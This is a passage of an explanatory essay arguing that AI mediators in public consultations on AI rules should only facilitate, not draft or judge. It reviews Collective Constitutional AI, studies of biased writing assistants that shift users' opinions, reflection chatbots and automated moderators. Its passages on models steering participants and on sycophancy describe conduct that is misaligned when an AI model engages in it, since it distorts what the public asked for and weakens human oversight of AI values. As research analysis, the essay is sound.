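# Restricting AI mediators to facilitation rather than drafting or judging

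## What roles a model can play when people set rules for AI

An AI mediator is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that helps a group of people exchange views and, in some designs, reach a decision. Governments already use such systems in public consultations, and a few AI developers have consulted the public about how their own models should behave. A value-setting process is an organised procedure in which people decide what rules or values an AI system should follow. A model that helps run this process could affect later models, because they will learn from the results. One possible safeguard is a role restriction, a rule that lists what a model may and may not do. A strict version would let the model help people talk to each other, but not write the text they vote on or choose between texts.

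Developers now mostly set these rules themselves. They describe the behaviour they want in documents with names like "constitution" or "model spec", and train their models to follow them. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, objects that a few employees do this informally and behind closed doors, and that those employees resemble neither the American public nor the companies' users worldwide. The realistic alternative to a consultation that uses a model is often to hold no consultation.

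### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, asked roughly a thousand Americans to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes who did what at each step, so readers can identify where a model was used or could have been.

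The 1,002 participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start with, because people in pilot runs without examples had been confused and had proposed things outside the scope. They took the idea for seven of the seeds directly from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds changed the result, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That seems right about the votes but is less convincing about the statements, because early participants read the seeds as examples and then wrote the statements that everybody after them voted on.

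The researchers moderated the 1,127 statements by hand, cutting them to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and anything irrelevant or too garbled to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it ("Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users"). Some of these decisions were substantive. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they judged that the model could not do so. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with an e-mail account could report such activity.

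Software did the grouping. One statistical procedure (principal components analysis) turned each person's votes into a point on a two-dimensional map, and another (k-means) split the points into clusters, which came out as two opinion groups. Each statement $s$ then received a score for "group-aware consensus", the product over all groups $g$ of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it:

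$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives a lower score to statements with lopsided support. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.475; if 86% of each agree, it is 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Only the second example would pass. Dividing people into groups differently could change which statements pass.

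For the remaining editing, two people independently split the statements into separate ideas, three people independently merged the duplicates, and each team settled its differences by discussion. Finally, the researchers rewrote every principle as a training instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

A language model took part only afterwards, in training. Anthropic used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of answers against written principles and its preferences then guide the training. The public's principles had no weights or order of priority, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left trade-offs between them up to the model. For comparison, they trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's constitution. The two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts. The models did about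 equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

### Seven roles, from translating to judging

A language model could now attempt nearly everything the researchers did by hand in 2023. The roles below divide up that work, in roughly the order they arise in a consultation.

*Translating* means putting what one participant wrote into another participant's language. *Clarifying* means helping a participant say what they mean, by asking a question or offering a plainer wording of their point. *Moderating* can mean either deciding which contributions other participants see or managing turns in a live discussion. *Clustering* means sorting participants or their comments into groups by similarity. *Summarising* means replacing many contributions with a shorter account, as the merging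 of duplicates in 2023 did on a small scale.

*Drafting* is writing the final text or the candidate statements that participants vote on or rate. *Judging* is scoring, ranking or choosing between candidate texts. It also includes predicting how participants would rank them, because the model makes the choice if its prediction is acted on.

For the purpose of restricting a model's role, facilitation means helping people exchange views without adding a proposal or making a choice for the group. Translating, asking clarifying questions and managing turns all qualify. Rejecting a contribution does not, even when the rejection is obviously right, because it makes a choice for the group. Clustering and summarising are harder to classify. Neither has to introduce a proposal, but both determine what the group sees of its own opinions, and in the 2023 process the formula that selected the principles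 used the clusters directly.

A mediator in any of these roles can steer the group, which means shifting what it decides for reasons other than the participants' own. For example, a translator can steer by always picking the milder of two words. The roles differ in how far the mediator can steer and how easily anyone would notice.

### Two published lists of uses

People who study AI in public participation have made their own lists of roles, and neither of the two below separates the roles quite this way.

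The longer one is in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of a 2026 study by the OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The chapter sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses: information development, sense-making, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation and participation architecture. Simulation (such as picturing a redesigned street) and participation architecture (such as building the platform) concern the setting more than the exchange. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), sense-making, virtual assistance and translation are currently the most widespread uses.

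*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) gives the shorter list, which has five roles for AI: moderation, translation, summarization, writing assistance and facilitation. The list comes from Democratic Commons, a project in which more than thirty researchers at Sciences Po and Sorbonne University work with people who run civic platforms.

| Role | Who did it in Collective Constitutional AI | Nearest OECD use | Nearest Democratic Commons role |
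|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | No such step | Translation, transcription | Translation |
| Clarifying | Researchers, when they reworded unclear statements | Information development | Writing assistant |
| Moderating | Researchers | Moderation; facilitation for speaking time | Moderation; facilitation for civil debate |
| Clustering | Statistical software | Sense-making | None |
| Summarising | Researchers, when they merged duplicates | Sense-making | Summarization |
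| Drafting | Participants; researchers for the seeds and the final format | Information development; partly facilitation | Writing assistant, for a participant's own contribution |
| Judging | Participants, by voting; researchers set the cut-off | None | None |

Neither list has a separate entry for judging, but one of the OECD's examples of sense-making includes it. The operators of a Massachusetts platform for commenting on draft laws are testing a feature that would summarise and rank citizens' testimonies on a bill. The OECD chapter also includes drafting tools among its examples of facilitation, although it describes a facilitator as someone who neither provides content nor directs outcomes. One of these tools, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, writes statements on a group's behalf, and two others prepare draft reports.

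The OECD groups tools by the task they help with and acknowledges in the chapter that its categories overlap, so the label isn't a mistake. But an organiser who borrowed it and wrote "the model may only facilitate" into the rules of a value-setting process would allow a system that drafts.

The writing assistant in the Democratic Commons list also combines two functions. Reber defines it as helping citizens formulate their contributions better, and also as suggesting, before others see a contribution, a rewording they would find more acceptable. Someone who writes "ban it" and accepts the suggestion "regulate it carefully" has made the contribution more acceptable but has also changed position. The Democratic Commons work adds test questions for each role. Reber applies the principle that every participant deserves equal consideration by asking whether a moderating AI is more severe on certain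 ideas, whether a translating one alters them, whether a summarising one gives them less space, and whether a facilitating one, which has the mildest role, intervenes on them more.

### Circularity

All of these worries apply even to a consultation about parking. Consultations about AI also raise a worry about circularity, because a model that helps set the rules for AI may write its own leanings into the rules that later models learn from.

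The loop begins with a model that has leanings. Both models that Huang and colleagues trained reflected the liberal end of American political opinion better than the conservative end, and changing the constitution made no measurable difference to that pattern. If such a model takes a role in a value-setting process, its leaning can get into the text through a softer verb, a well-chosen example, or a minority objection left out of a summary. The developer trains the next model on that text, and that model helps with the next revision. By then, the participants may have used it for a year or two and moved somewhat towards its views, so that they sincerely ask for things they would not have asked for before.

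AI models have already helped write a document used to train AI models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training, and it states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". It lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the acknowledgements, these models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases "provided first-draft text" for the human authors. People still led the writing. Askell wrote the majority of the document, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The acknowledgements don't state how much of the models' text survived. Even that amount would not fully measure the models' influence, because a first draft can determine what a section is about even if none of its sentences remain.

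Askell and colleagues would not call this contamination, because they want Claude to endorse its values on reflection and expect values that others merely impose to be brittle. They look forward to a version with contributions "from the very model being trained on the document". This is a serious argument when a company is describing the character it hopes its model will have, since the company learns something if the model objects to a passage. It applies poorly to a public process, where the text is supposed to record what the participants think. Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will recognise much of itself in the document, but that recognition is weaker evidence when an earlier Claude supplied first drafts.

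A toy calculation can illustrate how much the size of the model's role matters, though the numbers are invented and only the shape of the result is meaningful. Opinion is a position on a line, with the people starting at 0 and the model at 1. In each round, the text combines the model's leaning, with weight $a$, and the people's view, with weight $1-a$. The next model adopts the text exactly, while the people move towards the current model by a share $c$ of the gap between them.

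Take $a=0.5$ and $c=0.1$. In the first round the text lands at 0.5, and so does the next model, while the people drift to 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. In the second round the text lands at 0.3 and the people at 0.14, which leaves a gap of 0.16. Every round multiplies the gap by $a-c$, so the people's total drift is a geometric series:

$$c\left(1+(a-c)+(a-c)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{c}{1-a+c}$$

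With these numbers, the people end up 0.17 of the way to where the model started. Cutting the model's share of the text to $a=0.05$ lowers this to 0.10, so a smaller role reduces the drift but doesn't remove it.

The drift cannot fall to zero here, because it is 0.09 even at $a=0$, when the model writes none of the text. That remainder comes from people using the model in daily life, and no rule about consultations changes it. When the model writes everything ($a=1$), the people end up exactly where the model began, and a small $c$ only makes this take longer. In all these cases the people, the text and the model finish in the same place, so an organiser who looked only at the last round would find complete agreement and no sign that anyone had moved.

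Real training does not follow the text as closely as the toy model assumes. If each new AI model moves only halfway from its predecessor's leaning to that of the text, the drift at $a=0.5$ rises from 0.17 to 0.29, because the old leaning persists and people keep encountering it. Opinions also do not lie on a line, and people have other influences, some of which will counter the drift. The toy model can be used to compare larger and smaller roles, but not to forecast actual drift.

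### Facilitative and evaluative mediators

Mediators in legal disputes had a version of this argument thirty years ago. In *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996), the American law professor Leonard Riskin proposed classifying mediators partly on a scale from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator assumes the parties understand their situation best and helps them communicate, mostly by asking questions. An evaluative mediator assumes they want some direction, so he or she tells them how strong their cases are, predicts what a court would do, or proposes terms.

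Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love, also law professors, replied the same year in *"Evaluative" Mediation Is an Oxymoron* that evaluating is not mediating. They argued that an assessment nearly always favours one side, so a mediator who gives one stops being neutral. They also argued that parties who expect a verdict direct their arguments at the mediator and stop trying to work something out with each other. In their view, evaluation is a good service that belongs to judges, arbitrators and experts, and it should go by its own name.

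Parties often want a mediator to evaluate their case, because someone about to turn down an offer would like to know what a court is likely to award. This argument for evaluation is weaker when the subject is values for AI. A mediator who predicts a judgment is predicting a decision made outside the mediation, and the parties can get a second opinion or go to trial and find out. There is no comparable ruling to predict on how a chatbot should treat a grieving user. A model that evaluates drafts on that question is either reporting its own leaning or guessing what the participants would say, although they could be asked directly.

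A biased human mediator affects only the disputes they handle, but one model can mediate a thousand small groups at once with the same bias in each, so the errors may not cancel out when organisers combine the results. However, organisers can rerun a model on the same transcript and compare the outputs, which they can't do with a human mediator.

### Three questions to ask of every role

A single word like "facilitation" hides differences between the roles, so it is more useful to ask the same questions about each one. One question is how much the model can add, which is the share $a$ in the toy example. This should be estimated by how far the result could move if the model were biased in one direction, not by how many words the model writes. A translating model writes every word the reader sees and should add nothing, while a moderating model may write no words and still remove a position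 from the debate.

It can be hard for participants to see what a model added. Someone who reads both languages can check a translation, but the people who need it cannot. Everyone can read a draft, but they do not see the other drafts the model might have written. Clusters are even harder to check by eye. Huang and colleagues published their anonymised data and the code that produced the constitution, so an outsider can redo the grouping, but few of the thousand people who voted would know how.

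Whether participants can undo a change to the text depends as much on the timetable as on the model's role. In 2023, people rather than a model merged and reworded the principles, but they did so after the public had finished voting, so a participant who disliked a merged principle could not vote against it. A clumsy summary in the middle of a discussion is a smaller problem if the people it describes can object before anyone acts on it. Once a developer has trained a model on the text, undoing the effect of a sentence takes another round of training.

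## Translating and helping participants say what they mean

Before a group can discuss or vote, each participant has to put a view into words. A model can help by translating, rewording or asking questions. This use of a model seems safest because it involves one person at a time, who knows what they meant and can decline the help, although people seldom declined it in recent experiments.

### Translation and plain language

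A translator sometimes has to add information, because languages differ in what they require a speaker to specify. Suppose a participant proposes "AI should not lie to you about what it is". French has no exact match for "should not" here. "Ne devrait pas" is closer to "ought not to", and "ne doit pas" is closer to "must not". French also has a familiar "you" (*tu*) and a polite or plural one (*vous*), and the English sentence doesn't show which the participant meant. A model might reasonably produce "L'IA ne doit pas vous mentir sur ce qu'elle est". Someone translating that back into English could well write "AI must not lie to you about what it is".

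The participant's version leaves some room for exceptions, such as a user who asks the chatbot to play a human character. The translation reads as a prohibition, and a model trained on it might refuse the role. Neither side is likely to notice the change, because the participant can't read the French and the French speakers see a fluent sentence with no sign that the translator had a choice.

A model's training affects which way it leans in such cases. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews research in which English-centred training made models perform worse and show stronger biases in other languages. Models also express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A translating model is therefore likely to be least reliable for the participants who most need translation. Organisers can limit the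 effect of errors by treating the original as the authoritative text and paying bilingual readers to check a sample, especially for words like "should", "must" and "may".

Simplifying a text within one language raises similar problems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) gives the example of iDem, an EU-funded project that builds tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences it assessed in European Parliament and United Nations documents required simplification. A small language model marks what needs changing in a sentence, and a larger one rewrites it.

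Sharoff's example starts from a sentence that gives life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018-20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the model's version, babies born in that period "were expected to live" to 77 if they were boys and 81 if they were girls. This is much easier to read, and the rounding hardly matters, since it only shrinks the gap between the sexes from 4.2 years to 4. The phrase "were expected to live" changes the meaning more. Statisticians normally calculate life expectancy at birth by assuming that the death rates of those years will last for the baby's whole life, so the figure describes mortality in 2018-20 and doesn't forecast how long those babies will live. If medicine keeps improving, they will live longer on average. The simplified sentence reads as a forecast, and a reader who needs the simple version is unlikely to notice the difference.

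Sharoff also suggests using models to turn personal stories into structured arguments, because deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning and overlook people who don't write that way. This requires much more of the model. A woman who writes that her father spent his last months talking to a chatbot may want limits on such chatbots, or better ones, or she may not have decided. A model that turns her story into an argument has to pick one of these for her, when it could instead ask her what she wants.

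### Rewording a participant's own text

Early results on rewording were encouraging. In 2023 Lisa Argyle, Ethan Busby and colleagues recruited 1,574 people with varying views on gun control and paired them up for online discussions, according to the science magazine Nautilus. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested friendlier ways for some of them to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved mutual understanding without changing people's views on policy, according to the summary by Enríquez and colleagues. That is close to ideal if the aim is a better conversation. In a value-setting process, however, the messages are also the record of what people want, so it matters how a reworded message reads to someone who never saw the original.

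In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions, each as an agreement score, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. One of three models (Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek) then wrote a paragraph based on one of those three inputs. Participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the model's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

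About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which a model had written. With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on scales from 0 to 100. They also seemed more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded hesitant gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained 2.6. An organiser reading the reworded contributions to learn which rules people feel strongly about would have trouble telling firm opinions from tentative ones.

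The distortion depended on how much the participant had written first. Averaged over twenty such scales, it was 10.5 points when the model received only the agreement score and 10.2 when it received the list of reasons. When the model received the participant's full paragraph, the distortion fell to 6.0 points if the model was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. Asking people to write their own version first therefore removes about half of the distortion.

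Writers in this study were unusually well placed to notice a change because they had their own paragraph to compare. To make people more alert, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers in a new sample that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Training a separate model to select less distorted paragraphs did help, but users liked the results less.

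The writers' judgement deserves some weight. Just over half of those who preferred the model's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did, and many people do recognise their view when somebody else puts it well. But most writers also objected to the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. The two findings are compatible if a model captures someone's reasons but overstates how strongly they hold their opinion. A participant's approval of the wording is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the text says what they mean. An organiser could deal with part of this by asking participants to rate the strength of their own opinion and keeping the rating beside the text.

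### Suggestions that appear during writing

Autocomplete suggests wording earlier, before people have finished the thought. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

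Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell have since found the same thing on other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In a survey after the writing task, participants' opinions had moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Two further results, reported in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, should concern an organiser more. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

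A likely explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the argument out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined this process as people wrote and found that, when suggestions appeared at the cursor, writers stopped searching their own memory for ideas and began evaluating and building on what the assistant offered. They could still reject any suggestion, but the assistant had already set the subject.

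These experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so they don't measure what an ordinary one would do. *Reactive Writers* points out that even an apparently neutral assistant has to choose which examples and framings to present. A value-setting process should therefore turn off autocomplete in the box where people write their opinions. A spelling checker provides most of the legitimate benefit.

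 Organisers lose little by doing so, because people can still ask for a rewording once they have a full draft of their own.

### Questions before a group discussion

Even a question can introduce a consideration the participant did not raise, as "have you thought about what this would cost?" does. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues tested a chatbot that mostly asks questions with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes) or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

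Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes with the chatbot, others spent the same time answering a fixed set of questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The fixed questions covered the same topics as the chatbot: what the participant thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. Participants who had done the same activity then talked in groups by text for ten minutes, without AI.

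Li and colleagues published the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot had to reply in two or three sentences, and could not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the participant's position, or try to make that position less extreme. But it could point out an assumption and directly introduce one competing consideration. In the last two minutes it moved on to summarising the participant's view. Supplying a counterargument falls outside a strict definition of facilitation, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the counterargument from the effect of the questions.

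The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme that political scientists developed for rating political debate. It gives marks for things like justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus. Li and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{chatbot}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

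The groups that used the chatbot scored higher than the video groups ($d=0.31$) and the groups that answered the fixed questions ($d=0.27$). The first difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The fixed questions produced no detectable gain over the video.

These effects are modest and came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. The chatbot made no difference in the 88 groups without opposing views. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for the other side than those who had answered the fixed questions, but most such differences faded after everyone had taken part in a discussion.

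Google's Gemma 4 scored the messages and had also run the reflection chats, so people who had just talked to it may have picked up phrasing that it scores highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and, for 108 messages, against human ratings, and found good agreement, which reduces this concern. Human ratings of all the messages, by people who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot, would be a stronger check.

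Opinions also moved during the chats, and the timing is informative:

| | Chatbot | Fixed questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (7-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

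By the end, participants in all three conditions had moved about equally far and in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot brought forward changes that discussion would have caused anyway, and did not systematically steer people. That is plausible for their design, but it relies on a later discussion with other humans. The Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic's chatbot in 2023 never met as a group, so if a chatbot had prepared them, its effect would have carried directly into their votes. Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully designed neutral chatbot could steer opinion unintentionally, and they call for published prompts and further audits.

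### Reflection or steering?

Two further experiments, with 5,000 participants in all, are harder to interpret. Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez describes them in the working paper *Beyond argumentation*. Both tested a "Socratic" dialogue, in which a model prompted people to set out the arguments for their own position. The first experiment, on gun regulation and mental health, compared the dialogue with writing a reflective paragraph alone, talking to a model about one's emotions, and having a model correct one's grammar. The dialogue moderated extreme positions more than these alternatives did. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again moderated them, most of all on abortion, and also gave more to causes associated with the other party.

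There is fairly good reason to call this reflection. The model offered no information of its own, and the comparison with grammar correction shows that contact with a chatbot was not enough to produce the effect. In the transcripts, people considered more alternative perspectives, though their arguments did not improve.

There are also reasons for doubt. The effect was concentrated among people with low initial confidence, little contact with the other party and a tendency to follow cues from political elites. Someone who rarely hears the other side has a lot to gain from reflection, but someone who readily follows authority may also follow a hint in a chatbot's question. Enríquez found that participants felt equally in control in every condition, but that doesn't show whether they were reflecting or following hints. In other experiments Enríquez and colleagues describe, people saw a chatbot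 that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, though both were equally biased in opposite directions.

*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), the registered plan for the gun regulation experiment, lists movement from an extreme stance towards the middle as a primary outcome. People at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so if a dialogue just made everyone less sure and their answers more variable, extreme participants would appear to moderate even if the questions didn't push them towards the centre. The donations suggest that the dialogue did more than this. A better test would include people who start in the middle, since real reflection should lead some of them to a firmer view.

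More moderate views are a poor measure of success when people are setting rules about AI, because an extreme rule, such as "A chatbot must never claim to be human", may be right. Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to make anyone less extreme, which suits a value-setting process better than aiming for moderation.

The team behind these experiments took its platform, deliberation.io, to Washington, D.C., in March 2025 for a public consultation on AI in education (The Stanford Daily, *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, 2025). Residents could use one of the platform's four components, an exchange with an AI agent that prompts reflection, to think through rules for AI.

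### Comparing a model's influence with a deliberative poll

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as a standard for telling good influence from bad. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. They argue that if talking to a model changes people's opinions in much the same way, that is some reassurance about the model. This standard doesn't require people to agree beforehand on which way opinions ought to move.

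They used results from four American polls, covering 65 proposals on 12 topics. Six of the topics concern chatbots, with proposals such as "AI Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default". They assigned 4,088 people to talk to one of six leading models, either about one of the topics or, as a control, about travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the political and the chatbot topics, but not for the travel conversations.

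A positive relation is a fairly loose test. Suppose a poll moved opinion on three proposals by +0.2, 0 and −0.2, and a model moved it by +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1. The correlation is 1, even though each of the model's shifts is 0.3 higher than the poll's and the third is in the wrong direction. Hewitt and colleagues recommend looking into large differences on individual questions, which would catch a case like this.

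On the political questions, deliberation in the polls had narrowed the spread of opinion and the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but after the chats the spread was slightly wider and the partisan gap had not shrunk. One possible reason is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, though Hewitt and colleagues did not test this.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede a more basic objection in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, an essay about the benchmark. A model could use faulty or one-sided arguments and still move people in the direction a poll would have moved them. The benchmark can't detect this because it compares only where people end up. They therefore want developers to use it alongside other tests, and never as a training target.

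For a value-setting process, the benchmark is better for flagging problems with a model than for certifying that it has none. It needs a recent deliberative poll on the same questions, and opinion about AI changes quickly. All six models also influenced people in similar ways, which Kroner Dale and colleagues find encouraging. But an organiser who replaced one model with another could easily miss a leaning that they share.

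### Open conversation or a fixed list

The risk in a free conversation grows with the model's ability to persuade, which is already considerable. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which model-written messages shifted policy attitudes as effectively as human-written ones, and Hewitt and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that leading models can persuade people substantially on political issues. A reflection chatbot is not instructed to persuade, and the models in DeliberationBench shifted opinion less than models instructed to persuade did in earlier research. Still, the organiser is relying on a page of instructions to keep a persuasive system from influencing people in thousands of private conversations, and Röttger and colleagues found that an instruction to preserve people's stance had no significant effect.

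A fixed list of questions avoids most of this. Every participant gets the same wording, and anyone who finds a question leading can say so before the consultation opens. But Li and colleagues tested almost exactly that, and it didn't improve the discussions. It also left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did ($d=0.14$), and they rated their own understanding of the policy lower. Li and colleagues compare this with a 2013 experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, in which explaining step by step how a policy would work showed people how little they understood and made their views less extreme. That moderating effect is uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) cites a paper by Crawford and Ruscio that reports three failed attempts to replicate it.

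Keeping the model out of open conversation therefore gives up some benefits, and whether the remaining ones are enough also depends on the other roles. As a compromise, the model could choose each question from a list that people have written and published, without adding any words of its own. It could still steer participants, for example by putting the hard questions mainly to one side. But an organiser could detect that by counting how often supporters and opponents received each question, which is far easier than judging the tone of thousands of free conversations. Li and colleagues did not test a design like this, so it is unknown how much of the chatbot's benefit it would keep.

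## Moderating the group's discussion

When a group discusses rules for AI, a moderator usually has to keep time, bring in quiet members and keep the discussion on topic. Moderators differ greatly in how much content they add. Managing turns and time adds none. Recapping and questioning shouldn't add any ideas either, but they return the group's attention to some of its ideas and not others. A moderator who introduces missing arguments is openly adding content.

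A moderator's remarks also reach everyone in the group at once, unlike those of a chatbot that helps one person reflect. A member who finds a remark convincing may then persuade the others with her own arguments.

### Managing turns and time

Stanford University's automated moderator, which runs small-group video discussions in the university's online deliberative polls, has a very limited role. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), it controls the speaking queue, nudges people who haven't volunteered to talk, steps in when someone is uncivil, and moves the group through an agenda of proposals. Near the end, it helps the group write questions for a panel of experts. Speakers get 45 seconds at a time, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The software asks members to vote on whether they have covered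 the arguments on a proposal, so they decide when to move on.

Little of this moderation requires a language model, and a queue or a timer can't introduce a bias about AI into the rules. Detecting incivility and nudging quiet members need more care. The software can mistake blunt speech for abuse, and would then interrupt some people more than others. Nudging can change the outcome if quiet people tend to hold different views from talkative ones. But those views are the participants' own, so this isn't steering, and most organisers would consider the result more representative.

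Stanford automated moderation because the developers realised that training thousands of human moderators would be too hard, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The institute says Alice Siu, who helps lead the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab, hopes to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once.

The most direct comparison with human moderators comes from Finland. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to one of three versions of the same deliberative poll: in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. Groups of about ten discussed two citizens' initiatives on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. In all three versions, participants learned about the topics and changed their opinions in the same direction. The amount of change differed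 only slightly.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. If the three versions were equal in size, each had only about 22 groups, which is too few to rule out a modest difference. Two of the researchers, Siu and James Fishkin, also belong to the lab that co-developed Stanford's platform. Still, if automated moderation had pushed opinion strongly one way, the online groups without a human moderator should have ended up with different opinions from the other groups.

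Technology companies have used Stanford's moderator to consult the public about AI. At an October 2023 forum organised by Meta, Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a second forum, in November 2025, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft). Participants were wary of agents handling medical or financial matters, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to ask users about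 their culture instead of inferring it from location or language.

The moderator adds almost no content in these forums, but people supply a lot of it beforehand. The 2023 agenda consisted of 38 prepared proposals, with background material and a list of pros and cons. An advisory committee checked the material and provided many of the experts. Anthropic's participants that year had more control over the agenda, because they could add their own statements.

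After the 2023 forum, the share of people who thought that AI had a positive impact rose in every country, including from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. An AI company helped to run the forum, so the cause of this shift matters. The moderator is an unlikely cause, because it makes no claims about AI. The briefing material, the experts, the other participants and experience with AI are more likely causes. The share of people who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points over the same period. Limiting the moderator doesn't make a consultation neutral, but it leaves most of the influence with briefing papers and expert panels, which outsiders can inspect.

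### Recapping and questioning

Facilitators built on language models usually comment on what people have said as well as keeping time. The best evidence on the effects comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In this study by Google DeepMind researchers, 879 participants in groups of three divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities.

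Each group completed three rounds, each with three charities and a different type of facilitation. Everyone first divided the round's budget privately, then the group chatted by text for five minutes, and then everyone divided it again. Participants knew that groups in closer agreement would have more weight in the final donation, so they had a reason to agree.

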